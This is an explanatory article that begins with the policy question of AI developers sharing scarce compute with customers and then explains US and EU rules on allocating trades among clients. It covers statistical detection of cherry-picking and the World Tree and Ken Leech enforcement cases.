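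A release rule would help customers only if "release" meant useful access. Otherwise, a developer could put a model on sale at 100 times the usual price, or reserve enough chips for only a few thousand users, and start counting the 90 days. The rule would also have to cover interruptions. If Patel's rule had applied in June 2026, the government order that took Fable 5 offline might also have stopped Anthropic's research with Mythos 5, perhaps unintentionally.

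Both rules restrict only research on future models, so a developer could still use its new model from day 0 to design drugs or improve its own coding tool. A customer in either business would remain behind while it waited for access.

Lifland would rather slow AI down by capping the computing power that developers use for AI research. Amodei is open to a cap but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because he thinks this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A cap could do more for customers who are short of capacity. If a developer wanted to spend 70% of its compute on research and the law allowed only 50%, the share left for everything else would rise from 30% to 50%. Customers would benefit if the company used the extra chips to serve them, but it might use them for its own products or buy fewer chips.

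## What must an asset manager do when several accounts want the same trade?

Even with a cap on research compute, a developer would still decide who gets the rest. Asset managers make similar decisions every trading day, sometimes when their own money is competing with their clients' money for the same trade, and American law has regulated how they do it since 1940.

Suppose a manager wants to buy 5,000 shares of a stock for a pension fund, 3,000 for a family trust and 2,000 for itself. It sends a broker one order for all 10,000 shares, but the broker can buy only 4,000, at an average price of $20.05. The stock closes that day at $21, so the 4,000 shares have gained 95 cents each, or $3,800 in total. The table shows three ways to divide the shares.

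| Account | Shares wanted | Pro rata | Manager first | Clients first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | 5,000 | 2,000 (gains $1,900) | 1,250 ($1,187.50) | 2,500 ($2,375) |
| Family trust | 3,000 | 1,200 ($1,140) | 750 ($712.50) | 1,500 ($1,425) |
| Manager | 2,000 | 800 ($760) | 2,000 ($1,900) | None |

Under pro rata allocation, every account gets 40% of what it asked for. If the manager fills its own order first, it gets 1,200 more shares and takes $1,140 of gain from the clients. The clients would have trouble noticing, because both made money on the trade and neither knows what the other accounts asked for.

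If the stock had closed at $19.10 instead, the manager would have taken on an extra $1,140 of losses. Filling the manager's own orders first probably doesn't even out over time, though a manager might use this case to argue that it does. Shortages tend to come with the trades that are doing well, because a broker buying up to a price limit often falls short when the price rises past the limit, and usually completes the order when the price is falling.

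### The duty behind the rules

The main US statute is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, under which most asset managers are "investment advisers." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. The first paragraph of Section 206, which appears in Justia's *Prohibited transactions by investment advisers* (2023), makes it unlawful to use "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" a client. The second covers any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The SEC has to prove intent under the first paragraph but only negligence under the second. A firm could therefore break the second even if nobody meant to cheat, for example if someone carelessly set up its software to always fill the firm's own orders first.

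The third paragraph applies when a manager trades directly with its client, for example by selling the client shares from the manager's own account. The manager must disclose this in writing and get the client's consent before completing the trade. The fourth paragraph lets the SEC write rules to prevent fraud.

The Act neither explains how to divide a trade nor defines a fiduciary duty. The courts found that duty in section 206, most importantly in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc., et al* (1963). Capital Gains published a monthly investment newsletter for about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. According to the case brief *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc*, six times in 1960 the firm bought a stock shortly before recommending it as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within a few days of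 the newsletter's release, and the firm sold its shares.

The Supreme Court held that the SEC could get an injunction requiring the firm to tell subscribers about this practice, without proving that the firm meant to harm them or that they had lost money. A firm that profits from a brief rise in a stock's price has a reason to recommend whatever its readers can push up, even if it sincerely likes the stock, and readers can't allow for that if they don't know about it. The Court concluded that Congress intended the Act to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might sway an adviser, even unconsciously.

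The second half of that phrase has mattered a great deal. The Court required the firm to tell its subscribers about its purchases but didn't forbid it to buy first. US law on asset managers still relies heavily on disclosure.

*Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out the SEC's view of the duty. At the end of 2018, managers registered with the SEC looked after more than $84 trillion in about 41 million client accounts, and the SEC preferred broad principles to a detailed rule that would have to fit all of them. The first part of the duty, the duty of care, requires a manager to give advice in the client's best interest, seek good terms for the client's trades, and monitor the account for as long as they have agreed. The second, the duty of loyalty, forbids a manager to place its own interests ahead of the client's. The SEC adds that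 a manager can't favor its own accounts, or clients who pay higher fees.

The SEC had first proposed that a manager must "put its client's interest first." A trade group for large asset managers objected that this differed from the older wording, which said a manager must not subordinate the client's interest to its own, and the SEC went back to that wording. The difference might matter in the example, because a manager that took "first" literally would buy nothing for itself until both clients had their full 8,000 shares, while one that only has to avoid putting itself ahead can take 800 shares alongside them.

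### What clients can agree to

Pro rata allocation is common, but the SEC doesn't require it or any other particular method. A manager may consider each client's goals and its agreement with that client. For instance, it might offer shares in a start-up to a fund that specializes in start-ups before offering them to a retiree who wants steady income. A client can even agree that the manager won't offer it certain kinds of investment.

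An earlier draft of the SEC's interpretation said that a manager "must treat all clients fairly" when allocating investments. Some commenters took this to mean that a manager couldn't choose one client over another even with the second client's informed consent, and the SEC removed the sentence. The law firm SRZ notes in *SEC Releases Final Interpretation of the Standard of Conduct* that commenters also feared a rigid pro rata rule, and that allocation policies had been "a keen focus" of many SEC examinations.

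Without that sentence, a lot depends on what the manager discloses. It has to explain how it will allocate opportunities, in enough detail for the client to accept or reject the arrangement. The SEC considers it inadequate for a manager to disclose that it has "other clients" without describing how it will handle conflicts between them. It also objects when a manager says it "may" have a conflict that already exists. In the example, the manager would have to tell the pension fund that it buys the same stocks for itself, and on what terms.

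A large institution can understand a more technical explanation than an individual can. If a conflict is too complicated for the client to understand, the manager has to remove it or reduce it until the client can understand it.

Consent is the weak part of this system. A client can consent implicitly, by signing a contract or staying with the manager after receiving the disclosure, and the manager doesn't have to check that the client understood what was disclosed. It can't rely on the consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client didn't understand. But many people sign financial documents without reading them, and a manager will rarely know which clients have done so.

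The SEC limits what consent can excuse. If a manager discloses a conflict and the client consents, the conflict itself is not a violation, but the manager must still act in the client's best interest and may not take unfair advantage of the client's trust. A firm therefore probably couldn't protect itself by disclosing in its brochure that it always fills its own orders first, but it probably could by disclosing that it joins combined orders on the same terms as its clients.

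### Written policies and personal trading

A manager also has to write down its procedures. The SEC adopted its compliance rule, rule 206(4)-7, in 2003, after investigators found fund managers helping some investors trade in and out of funds at the expense of the rest. *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the document that accompanied the rule, describes executives overruling their own compliance staff for business reasons.

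Under the rule, each registered manager must adopt written policies that are reasonably likely to prevent violations, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer to run them. The SEC leaves the contents to the manager, because a small firm with one line of business needs much less than a large one with many. But where relevant, it expects the policies to cover how the manager allocates investment opportunities and divides combined trades, as well as the firm's own trading and its employees' personal trading.

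The manager must keep every policy that was in force during the past five years. An examiner can then compare an old trade with the policy that applied at the time, and the manager can't defend the trade with a policy written later. Lacking adequate policies is itself a violation, so the SEC can act before any client loses money.

The compliance officer must be senior enough to make colleagues follow the rules, but usually works for the firm whose trades he or she is checking. The SEC gave more protection to the compliance officers of mutual funds, which have their own boards of directors. The board, including most of its independent directors, approves the officer's appointment and pay, and only the board can dismiss the officer. The officer must also meet the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. The rule gives no comparable protection to the compliance officer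 of a firm that manages separate accounts for pension funds and families. The SEC also considered making managers hire outside experts to review their compliance, but decided against it at the time.

Rule 204A-1, which the SEC adopted in 2004, deals with employees' own investments. It requires every registered manager to have a code of ethics. The strictest parts apply to "access persons," who are roughly the employees who help make recommendations or can see clients' trades and holdings before the public does. They must report their own holdings within 10 days of taking such a role and every year after that, and their trades every quarter.

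Access persons also need the firm's approval before they buy into an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) or a private offering. These investments are often scarce, so an employee may be buying something that a client could have bought instead. The rule doesn't require approval for ordinary share purchases, though many firms do require it, and it doesn't stop employees from buying the same stocks as clients.

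Clients learn about this mainly from a brochure, Part 2A of a registration document called Form ADV. The manager must give clients the brochure before or when they sign a contract, and anyone can read it on an SEC website. Three of its items deal with competing accounts.

| Item | What the manager must describe | Where it applies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Whether it runs accounts that pay a share of their profits alongside accounts that don't, and how it handles the temptation to favor the first | The family trust, if it pays a performance fee and the pension fund doesn't |
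| 11 | Its code of ethics, and whether the firm or its staff buy the same securities as clients or trade at about the same time | The manager's own order for 2,000 shares |
| 12 | How it chooses brokers, whether and when it combines clients' orders, and what clients lose if it doesn't | The single order for 10,000 shares |

Item 6 covers a conflict that can arise even if the manager owns no shares. Suppose the trust pays the manager 20% of its gains, while the pension fund pays a flat fee. If the manager moves 500 shares from the pension fund to the trust, the trust gains another $475 and the manager earns $95 of it.

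These items call for descriptions of practices and conflicts, not results. A client can learn from the brochure that the manager allocates pro rata, but not how often the manager made an exception last year or whether the firm's own account did better than the clients' accounts on shared trades.

### Combining orders

If the manager in the example had sent the broker three separate orders, one would have had to go first, and buying for that account might have pushed up the price for the others. With a single order, all three accounts can pay the same price.

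Combining them created a legal worry, however. The Investment Company Act of 1940 restricts joint transactions between a mutual fund and its manager, and a combined order that includes the manager's own account might count as one. In 1995 a firm called SMC Capital described its procedures to the SEC's staff and asked whether they were acceptable. The staff answered with a no-action letter, which is a statement that they won't recommend enforcement if the firm does what it has described. Such a letter doesn't bind a court and covers only the facts in the request, but managers have used this one as a model ever since. SMC Capital had undertaken to do the following:

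- Disclose its policy on combined orders in Form ADV, and separately to its existing clients.
- Combine orders only when this fits its duty to seek good execution and its contract with each client.
- Favor no account. Every account in the order pays the average price for the day and a proportional share of the costs.
- Write an allocation statement *before* placing the order, listing the accounts and how much each is to get.
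- Follow the statement if the broker completes the order, and divide the shares pro rata if the broker doesn't.
- Depart from the statement only if every account still gets fair treatment. The firm must explain the reason in writing, and a compliance officer must approve it in writing within an hour of the market's opening on the next trading day.
- Keep separate records for each account, and hold clients' money and securities together no longer than it takes to settle the trade.
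- Take no extra pay for combining orders, and go on giving each client individual advice.

The allocation statement is the main safeguard against favoritism because the manager writes it before anyone knows whether the stock will close at $21 or $19. At that point, the manager can't tell which allocation would favor its own account. If it waited until the close, it could assign the profitable trades to itself.

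Using the average price removes a smaller temptation. Suppose the broker bought 2,000 shares at $20.00 and then 2,000 more at $20.10. If the manager took its 800 shares from the cheaper half, it would save $40 and the clients would pay $40 more, even though each account had received its pro rata number of shares. That's trivial on one trade, but a busy firm might make thousands a year.

The exception has a loose deadline. US stock markets open at 9:30 a.m. in New York, so the manager has until 10:30 the next morning to get approval, many hours after it has seen the closing price. Managers need time to correct mistakes, but during those hours a compliance officer's judgment is the main safeguard against passing off cherry-picking as a correction.

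The SEC's staff restated their position in *Investment Company Institute* (2017), a letter to the fund industry's trade association. They emphasized that the manager needs procedures to prevent the combined order from "systematically" disadvantaging any account. One account can do worse on one trade without anyone breaking the rules. The staff also repeated their 1995 remark that other allocation methods may be lawful.

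The 2017 letter dealt with a new European rule that made managers pay for investment research separately from trading. Some clients in a combined order would pay more toward research than others, so managers could no longer split every cost pro rata. The trade association warned that managers might have to send competing orders instead, which could mean worse prices for clients and help some at the expense of others. The staff accepted unequal research payments as long as every client paid the same average price and the same rate for execution.

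Futures traders got similar guidance in the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Allocations of "Bunched" Orders* (1995). Commission staff accepted an arrangement that gave all accounts the average price and divided partly filled orders among them pro rata.

### How each method can go wrong

Pro rata allocation depends on the size of each account's order, which the manager usually decides. A manager that expects a shortage can order more than it wants. Suppose the manager in the example ordered 5,000 shares for itself instead of 2,000. Orders would total 13,000 shares, and the manager's allocation from the 4,000 would rise from 800 to about 1,538. The formula would be the same, and the allocation statement would look regular.

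Inflating an order is risky in an ordinary trade, because the broker might fill it and leave the manager with 5,000 shares. The risk is much smaller in a popular IPO, where everyone knows there won't be enough shares. One way to prevent inflated orders is to tie each order to the size of the account, for example by buying enough to make the stock 1% of every portfolio. An examiner can then spot a request that is too large.

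Pro rata also works badly when there is very little to divide. If the broker could buy only 300 shares, the three accounts would get 150, 90 and 60. Small holdings can cost more to trade than they are worth, and bonds often come in large minimum amounts, so many managers set a minimum lot. With a minimum of 100 shares, only the pension fund would qualify, and someone would have to reassign the other 150 shares. A manager can abuse this by choosing the minimum, or the account that gets the leftovers, after the price has moved. Even if the manager is honest, a fixed minimum favors large accounts because small ones repeatedly fall below it.

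Under rotation, accounts take turns having their orders filled in full, which avoids splitting a trade into tiny pieces. Managers also use rotation when they can't combine orders, such as when some clients insist on using their own brokers. Accounts late in the line may pay more because earlier purchases can push up the price, but the order changes so that each account sometimes goes first.

A manager that rotates which account goes first can still favor one, because it decides when to trade. It can save its best idea for that account's turn. Suppose three accounts each go first once, on trades that gain $500, $500 and $5,000. The third has gained ten times as much as either of the others despite having the same number of turns. To tell whether a rotation is fair, the manager or someone checking on it therefore has to count the turns and also compare what they were worth.

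All these methods need exceptions. A client may have run out of cash, or may have told the manager never to buy tobacco stocks. A new account may have to catch up with the others. These are good reasons, but they are so common that a dishonest manager can usually find one. Written explanations help mostly because someone can read a year's worth of them together. If the manager often cites "insufficient cash" to leave the pension fund out of trades that make money, but never out of trades that lose it, cash probably isn't the reason.

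### Brokers and new issues

A broker that carries out customers' orders faces a simpler version of the problem and a more specific rule. Rule 5320 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, forbids brokers from trading ahead of their customers. A broker holding a customer's order for a stock generally can't trade for itself on the same side of the market at a price that would satisfy that order. If it does, it must immediately fill the customer's order at the same price or better, up to the size of its own trade.

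Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares at no more than $20.05, and the broker buys 400 for itself at $20.00. The broker must then fill 400 shares of the customer's order at $20.00 or less, even if it had disclosed the practice in a brochure.

The rule has exceptions. A broker can trade alongside large orders and institutions' orders if it has told those customers and given them the chance to insist on the protection. A separate trading desk can also keep trading if effective internal barriers prevent it from learning about customers' orders. For small customers, the rule is still close to a complete ban, and it's easier to check than a duty of loyalty because the broker's records show what it bought and when.

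FINRA also restricts who can buy new issues, the shares that a company sells in an IPO. The underwriters, the banks that run the sale, decide who gets shares, and the price often jumps on the first day. Under rule 5130, brokers generally can't sell new issues to accounts that benefit industry insiders, including brokers' employees and people who manage money for funds. Accounts in which such people hold no more than 10% are exempt. If the stock in the example were a new issue and the third account belonged to the firm's portfolio managers, the underwriter generally couldn't sell that account any of the 2,000 shares, even if the division were fair.

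Rule 5131 addresses spinning, in which a bank may give an executive shares in a promising IPO in the hope that the executive's company will hire the bank. The rule restricts banks from giving IPO shares to executives and directors of current or recent clients, and it forbids banks to offer shares in return for future business. Spinning benefits the bank at the expense of other investors who wanted the shares, even though the bank doesn't keep them.

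### European rules put clients first

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, has applied since January 2018. Under one of its detailed regulations, a firm may combine a client's order with others only if this is unlikely to work to any client's disadvantage overall. The firm must tell each client that combining might hurt them on a particular order, and it must have an allocation policy that covers partly filled orders.

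The rules so far resemble the SMC Capital conditions, but the EU has a different default when the firm's own order is combined with its clients' orders. If the broker can't complete the combined order, the clients get their shares before the firm does. In the example, the pension fund would get 2,500 shares, the trust 1,500, and the manager none. The $760 that the manager could keep under pro rata allocation would go to the clients.

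The firm may still take a proportional share if it can show that, without its own order, it couldn't have traded on such good terms or at all. For example, a seller might refuse to deal in fewer than 10,000 shares. The firm also needs procedures to prevent it from later reallocating its own trades in a way that harms clients.

An advantage of the American approach is that a manager that buys alongside its clients on equal terms shares their losses, and some clients prefer a manager with its own money at stake. But the European default is easier to enforce. If the firm's account holds shares from an order that left clients with less than they requested, the firm has to explain why it holds them, and an examiner doesn't need to work out whether the firm inflated its own request.

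### Investors in the same private fund

These examples all involve separate accounts, but in 2023 the SEC also tried to restrict favoritism among investors in the same private fund, such as a hedge fund or a private equity fund. Large investors often negotiate special terms, such as the right to withdraw their money early, in private agreements called side letters. If the fund runs into trouble, an investor with that right can leave with cash while the others keep the assets that nobody wants to buy.

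The SEC's rule would have stopped a manager from giving some investors better withdrawal rights, or more information about the fund's holdings, if the manager could reasonably expect this to materially harm the others. There were exceptions, including one for terms the manager offered to all investors. Managers could still have given other kinds of preferential treatment if they disclosed it. They would have had to disclose preferential treatment on important economic terms, such as lower fees, before a new investor put money in.

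Trade associations for private funds sued, and on June 5, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down all the private-fund rules, before managers had to comply with the part on preferential treatment. The SEC had based the rules on two provisions. The court held that one, from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, protects retail customers and doesn't cover investors in private funds. The other, the fourth paragraph of section 206, allows rules against fraud, but the court found that the SEC hadn't properly defined the fraud it wanted to prevent or shown how the rules would prevent it.

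The ruling did not change the manager's duty to its own clients. But in a private fund, the manager's client is usually the fund, not the people who invest in it. Other rules still forbid the manager from lying to those investors. An investor who wants to know whether someone else can withdraw before them must ask and get the answer written into the contract.

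## How is cherry-picking detected and proved?

A client whose contract promises fair treatment still can't see what the other accounts received. Usually only the manager's own staff, its broker or the SEC can compare all the accounts to find out whether the manager is favoring someone. One thing they look for is cherry-picking, in which a manager waits to see which trades gain and then assigns those to a favored account.

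### Why the delay matters

Managers often place combined orders through an omnibus account, without telling the broker at the time which client each trade is for. They assign the trades to clients later.

Suppose a manager makes two equal-sized trades one morning for two clients of equal size. By the close, the first trade has gained $10,000 and the second has lost $6,000. If each client gets half of both trades, each is up $2,000. If the manager waits until the close and gives the first trade to client A and the second to client B, A is up $10,000 and B is down $6,000. The manager has moved $8,000 from B to A without predicting anything. The two clients together are up $4,000 either way, so the firm's overall results look normal, and B sees only an ordinary losing trade.

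An allocation statement written that morning would have left the manager guessing. The longer it can wait, the more the choice is worth. Suppose that the gain or loss on a trade follows a bell curve centered on zero, and that its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is *σ* by the time the manager assigns the trade. If the favored account takes the trade only when it has gained, it gets all the gains and none of the losses, which is worth on average

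*σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ* per trade.

Random price moves grow with the square root of time. If *σ* is $10,000 after eight hours, it is $2,500 after half an hour, so waiting eight hours to assign a trade is worth about $4,000 and waiting half an hour is worth about $1,000. Requiring managers to assign trades within half an hour would remove most, but not all, of the temptation.

An examiner needs the time of the order, the time of the assignment, and the first-day return, which compares the price the account paid with the closing price. The two times show whether the manager had the opportunity to cherry-pick, and the returns suggest whether the manager did. Late assignments with no pattern in the returns may only be carelessness. The broker keeps its own record of when it filled each order, so a manager can't easily alter that time later.

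The test uses first-day returns, even though clients care about what they finally earn, because a manager assigning trades at the close knows only what has happened so far. Later price changes can't have influenced the assignment, and including them would only add noise.

### Counting winners

If a manager allocates trades honestly, the percentage of winners in each account should be close to the percentage among all the manager's trades. Suppose half of all trades win, but 70 of a favored account's 100 trades are winners. Under honest allocation, we'd expect about 50 winners, and the chance of 70 or more would be about 4 in 100,000. This chance is called a p-value.

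The same winning rate means much more when there are more trades.

| Winners in the favored account | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.3% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.004% |

A restrained cheat is therefore hard to catch. An account that wins 70% of the time needs roughly 60 trades before its expected result reaches a p-value of 1 in 1,000, while one that wins 55% of the time needs about 950.

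An account's win rate must be compared with that of the manager's other trades, rather than with the 50% expected from a coin toss. If 65% of all the manager's trades won in a given year, an account with 70 winners in 100 would be unremarkable, because honest allocation would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

A p-value is also easy to misread as the chance that the manager is honest. A p-value of one in a million means only that honest allocation would very rarely produce such a pattern. The chance that the manager is honest also depends on how common cheating is and on whether something else could explain the pattern.

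### Shuffling the trades

Counting winners treats a gain of $100 and a gain of $1 million alike. A manager could give two accounts equal numbers of winners and still put all the large ones in the same account.

Randomly reassigning the actual trades avoids this problem. The analyst keeps each trade's real size and first-day return and has a computer shuffle the trades among the accounts. After each shuffle, the computer adds up the favored account's first-day profit. If only 3 of 100,000 shuffles give the account at least as much profit as it really made, the p-value is about 3 in 100,000. The analyst doesn't have to assume that returns follow a bell curve or that every trade is equally important.

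In a small case, this can be done by hand. Suppose a manager makes six trades of equal size in a day. Three gain $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000 and go to the favored account. The other three lose the same amounts. Only one of the 20 ways to choose three trades from six gives the account that much, so the p-value is 1 in 20. One such day doesn't prove cherry-picking, but the chance of five in a row under random allocation is 1 in 3.2 million (20 to the fifth power).

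Shuffling also accounts for the fact that each winning trade given to one account is unavailable to the others. Suppose a manager splits 200 trades, 100 of them winners, equally between two accounts. If one account has 70 winners, the other must have 30. The simple count gave a p-value of 4 in 100,000, but only about 1 in 100 million of the possible equal splits gives the favored account 70 or more winners.

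### What can mislead the test

Both tests assume that an honest manager could have given any trade to any account, which is false if the accounts follow different strategies. One client may want stocks that are rising, while another wants stocks that have fallen and look cheap. The second client's purchases may often keep falling on the first day, even if they do well over the following year. An analyst can reduce this problem by shuffling trades only among accounts that could have held them, or by comparing trades in the same security on the same day.

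Trades can also be less independent than they look. A manager who buys the same bond ten times in an hour has in effect made one bet, and all ten purchases will probably win or lose together. If an account's 100 trades consist of ten such groups, and seven groups win, it has 70 winners in 100. But this is closer to 7 winners in 10, so the chance of doing that well by luck is about 17%, not 4 in 100,000. If the manager had an honest reason to assign each group together, the analyst should also shuffle it as a group.

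Searching through many accounts also creates false alarms. If a regulator tested 25,000 honest accounts, it should expect to find about one with a p-value of 4 in 100,000 or less. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of accounts searched. The same problem arises when an analyst chooses which accounts to call "favored" after seeing the results. A fresh set of trades, such as trades from a later year, would show whether the pattern continued.

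### World Tree Financial

The best court decision on this evidence concerns World Tree Financial, a small Louisiana firm that managed about $54 million for 161 clients. Wesley Perkins chose the investments, and his business partner, Priscilla Gilmore, was the chief compliance officer. Judge Higginson (2022) wrote in *Securities and Exchange Commission versus World Tree Financial, L.L.C* that Perkins placed most trades during the day but, 90% of the time, allocated them only after the markets had closed.

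In 2015 the surveillance team at World Tree's broker, Charles Schwab, was the first to notice allocations that looked like cherry-picking. An investigator asked for records showing how World Tree had decided them, and Gilmore sent him documents full of numbers that "made no sense" to him. When he asked for more, the couple said they didn't keep allocation records once they had finished allocating.

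At the trial in 2020, the SEC's expert, Cathy Niden, divided the accounts into those that Perkins or Gilmore controlled, those of most other clients, and those of one client, Matthew LeBlanc, and his business. Over three years, the first two groups got the trades with good first-day returns, and LeBlanc got those with bad ones. Niden put the chance of this pattern at less than one in a million if Perkins had allocated trades without regard to first-day returns.

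She also looked at several smaller sets of trades. One covered stocks that appeared in both favored and disfavored accounts, which makes it harder to attribute differences in returns to different strategies. Another covered trades on days when companies announced their earnings. Prices often jump on those days, so waiting to allocate trades is most profitable then.

The defense expert, Charles Theriot, argued that Niden had mixed real profits on some trades with paper profits on others, and had treated clients with different needs as if they should all earn the same. On appeal, the defendants also called her approach result-driven. But even if she had picked LeBlanc because his results were the worst of all 161 clients, correcting for that by multiplying her figure by 161 would still give a chance of only about 1 in 6,000.

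Perkins said LeBlanc had certain losses because he had "more money" and therefore more trades. That would explain why LeBlanc had more losing trades than other clients, but he should then also have had more winning ones. The trial judge found Perkins evasive and didn't believe him.

The court ordered Perkins and World Tree to give up $347,947 plus interest, and added penalties of $160,000 for Perkins, $300,000 for the firm and $80,000 for Gilmore. To estimate the profit from cherry-picking, Niden had compared what each group earned with what it would have earned if Perkins had divided all the trades pro rata. In the example of the two Monday trades, client A should have gained $2,000 but gained $10,000, so the excess is $8,000.

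The Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment in August 2022. The defendants had argued that the SEC needed direct evidence, such as an email or a witness to a particular rigged allocation. Niden had admitted that she couldn't say which individual trades were improper. The appeals court answered that reliable statistical evidence is acceptable, and that an overall pattern can show intent as well as conduct. The trial judge had reasoned that nobody allocates trades this way unknowingly.

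The court didn't hold that a small enough p-value is always sufficient proof. The trial judge also had the missing records and LeBlanc's testimony that he had never agreed to take the losses, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of who is telling the truth.

### When a court believed the manager

The SEC lost a similar case in Rhode Island in 2004. Its statistics seemed to show that the investment firm Slocum, Gordon & Co. had cherry-picked, but the court decided they showed the firm's "trading strategy in operation," according to Higginson. The court also believed an employee who had handled the paperwork for almost every trade and said nobody could have run such a scheme without her noticing.

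The two cases differed mostly in how the firms could explain the pattern. Unlike World Tree, Slocum Gordon had a strategy that could produce it and a witness who had watched the trades go through. World Tree had also thrown away the records that might have helped it.

Some trade allocations are so lopsided that an innocent explanation is unlikely. In *SEC v. K.W. Brown & Co.*, a 2007 Florida case, the defendants had taken more than 90% of the winning trades while investors got nearly 90% of the losing ones. The court found cherry-picking more likely than not, which is the standard of proof the SEC must meet in a civil case. In 2019 the SEC said there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance that an adviser, Joseph Buchanan, had allocated his profitable same-day trades at random.

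Defendants still object to cases that rest on statistics. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Paris et al* (Northern District of Illinois, 2022), the SEC alleged that an adviser had gained more than $630,000 at his clients' expense by assigning winning trades to his personal account. He and his firm moved to dismiss the complaint, arguing mainly that its cherry-picking claims relied solely on inferences from his trading data. The Fifth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois, but its reasoning counts against that argument. The SEC has said that cherry-picking is "difficult to detect" and that proving it often means drawing inferences from trading patterns.

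### Ken Leech and Western Asset

The largest recent case concerns Ken Leech, who ran investments at Western Asset Management, a bond firm that managed about $308 billion at the end of 2023. The SEC and federal prosecutors both charged him in November 2024.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), Leech began trading at about 5 a.m. in California and placed dozens of trades a day, mostly in futures and options on US government bonds. He phoned most of his orders to brokers. At around 1 p.m., he usually told his assistant in a single call which portfolios should get most of the day's trades. By then the exchange had set the day's settlement prices, and Leech had been able to watch prices on his screens for eight hours.

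He managed Macro Opportunities, a strategy he had created, and helped manage two much larger ones, Core and Core Plus. The SEC alleged that from January 2021 to October 2023 he gave trades with more than $600 million in net first-day gains to favored portfolios, mainly in Macro Opportunities, and trades with more than $600 million in net first-day losses to disfavored ones, mainly in Core and Core Plus. The SEC put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.

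It also alleged that the favored portfolios had net first-day gains in all 34 months, while the others had losses in every month. If each month were a coin toss, the chance of 34 gains in a row would be about 1 in 17 billion. A defender could reply that a skilled trader gains in more than half of all months, and the odds depend heavily on that skill. If Leech had an 80% chance of gaining each month, the chance of 34 gains in a row would be about 1 in 2,000.

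The SEC had evidence on that point. One of Leech's seven brokers had a standing instruction to assign his trades to Macro Opportunities, so he had little chance to choose a portfolio after the price had moved. Those trades showed no bias toward first-day gains. In October 2023, Western Asset took away his power to trade for the disfavored portfolios, so all his trades went to the favored ones. Over the next nine months, the favored portfolios roughly broke even on first-day returns.

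These comparisons are more convincing than the one-in-a-trillion figure. The trader and the strategy stayed the same, and the gains disappeared when he could no longer choose. Leech may have sent different kinds of trades to different brokers, and markets changed after October 2023, so neither comparison is a perfect experiment, but both gave the same result.

Trades on individual days are also hard to explain by strategy. On June 17, 2021, Leech sold options on 30-year Treasury bonds several times. He gave a trade with a loss of more than $1 million to the disfavored portfolios, split one with a gain of about $35,000 between the two groups, and gave one with a gain of about $164,000 to the favored portfolios. If that kind of option suited both groups when he split the trade, it is hard to see why the best trade went only to the favored group and the worst only to the disfavored group.

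Leech had reasons to favor Macro Opportunities. Each dollar in it could earn the firm about four times as much in fees as a dollar in the Core strategies, and his bonus depended on the firm's profits. That bonus was at least $28 million a year from 2018 to 2020 and fell to $21 million in 2022, according to SEC figures reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024). In March 2023 he also raised the amount of his deferred pay invested in the strategy from about $142,000 to about $19 million.

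Investors in the Core strategies could hardly have noticed the loss. In mid-2021, Macro Opportunities had about $13 billion and the two Core strategies about $166 billion. A $600 million gain is 4.6% of Macro Opportunities' assets, but the same loss is less than 0.4% of the Core strategies' assets. That loss was spread over nearly three years, and bond funds gain or lose that percentage in an ordinary week.

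In the fall of 2023, one of Leech's allocations puzzled a junior analyst at the firm, who took it to a more senior portfolio manager, and the two went through the trading records together. Bloomberg Law's *Ken Leech Concerns Were First Raised by Junior Wamco Analyst* (2025) draws this account from court filings. The firm then reviewed about 17,000 of his trades. Prosecutors also wanted to tell the jury that, more than a decade earlier, colleagues had played a game of trying to reconstruct his allocations. The judge excluded that testimony in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Leech Gets Wamco Trader ‘Parlor Game’ Excluded From Fraud Trial* (2026).

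Leech denied the fraud, and his lawyer cited his "unblemished record over nearly 50 years" (InvestmentNews, *Ken Leech formally charged by SEC, US Attorney's Office*). On June 12, 2026, during jury selection, he pleaded guilty to obstructing the SEC's investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charges. The table shows the status of the three cases on October 6, when the SEC (2026) announced its settlement with him.

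| Case | Accusation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors against Leech | Four counts of fraud and one of false statements | Guilty plea to one count of obstruction, fraud charges dropped, sentence still to come |
| SEC against Leech | Fraud through cherry-picking | Leech agrees to a $3 million penalty without admitting the allegations, and the court still has to approve |
| SEC against Western Asset | Failure to prevent the scheme and to supervise Leech | $100 million penalty, which the firm accepted in June without admitting or denying the findings |

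Leech's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb (2026), called the plea agreement favorable. Leech could have faced 65 years in prison if convicted on every original count, while the sentencing guidelines for obstruction suggest six to twelve months. Morningstar's *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade* concluded that the "bombshell story has since fizzled."

That is a fair description of the criminal case. No jury heard the statistics, so nobody knows whether they would have proved fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the one in World Tree. But Leech's guilty plea weakens the best innocent explanation for the delay, which is that he had already decided on the allocations when he placed his trades and the afternoon phone calls only recorded them. Kelly (2026), in *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million*, reports that prosecutors accused him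 of lying when he told the SEC he had "an allocation in mind" as he placed the trades. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Investment Officer Pleads Guilty* describes that testimony as the false evidence behind the obstruction charge. The plea isn't, however, an admission that he sorted trades by how they had performed.

If the court approves the settlement, investors will get $103 million from Leech and Western Asset together, about a sixth of the first-day losses the SEC alleged. Those losses were mostly on paper, and some of the trades may have recovered later. First-day results are therefore a poor measure of what clients finally lost, though they are a good way to find out whether a manager chose with hindsight.

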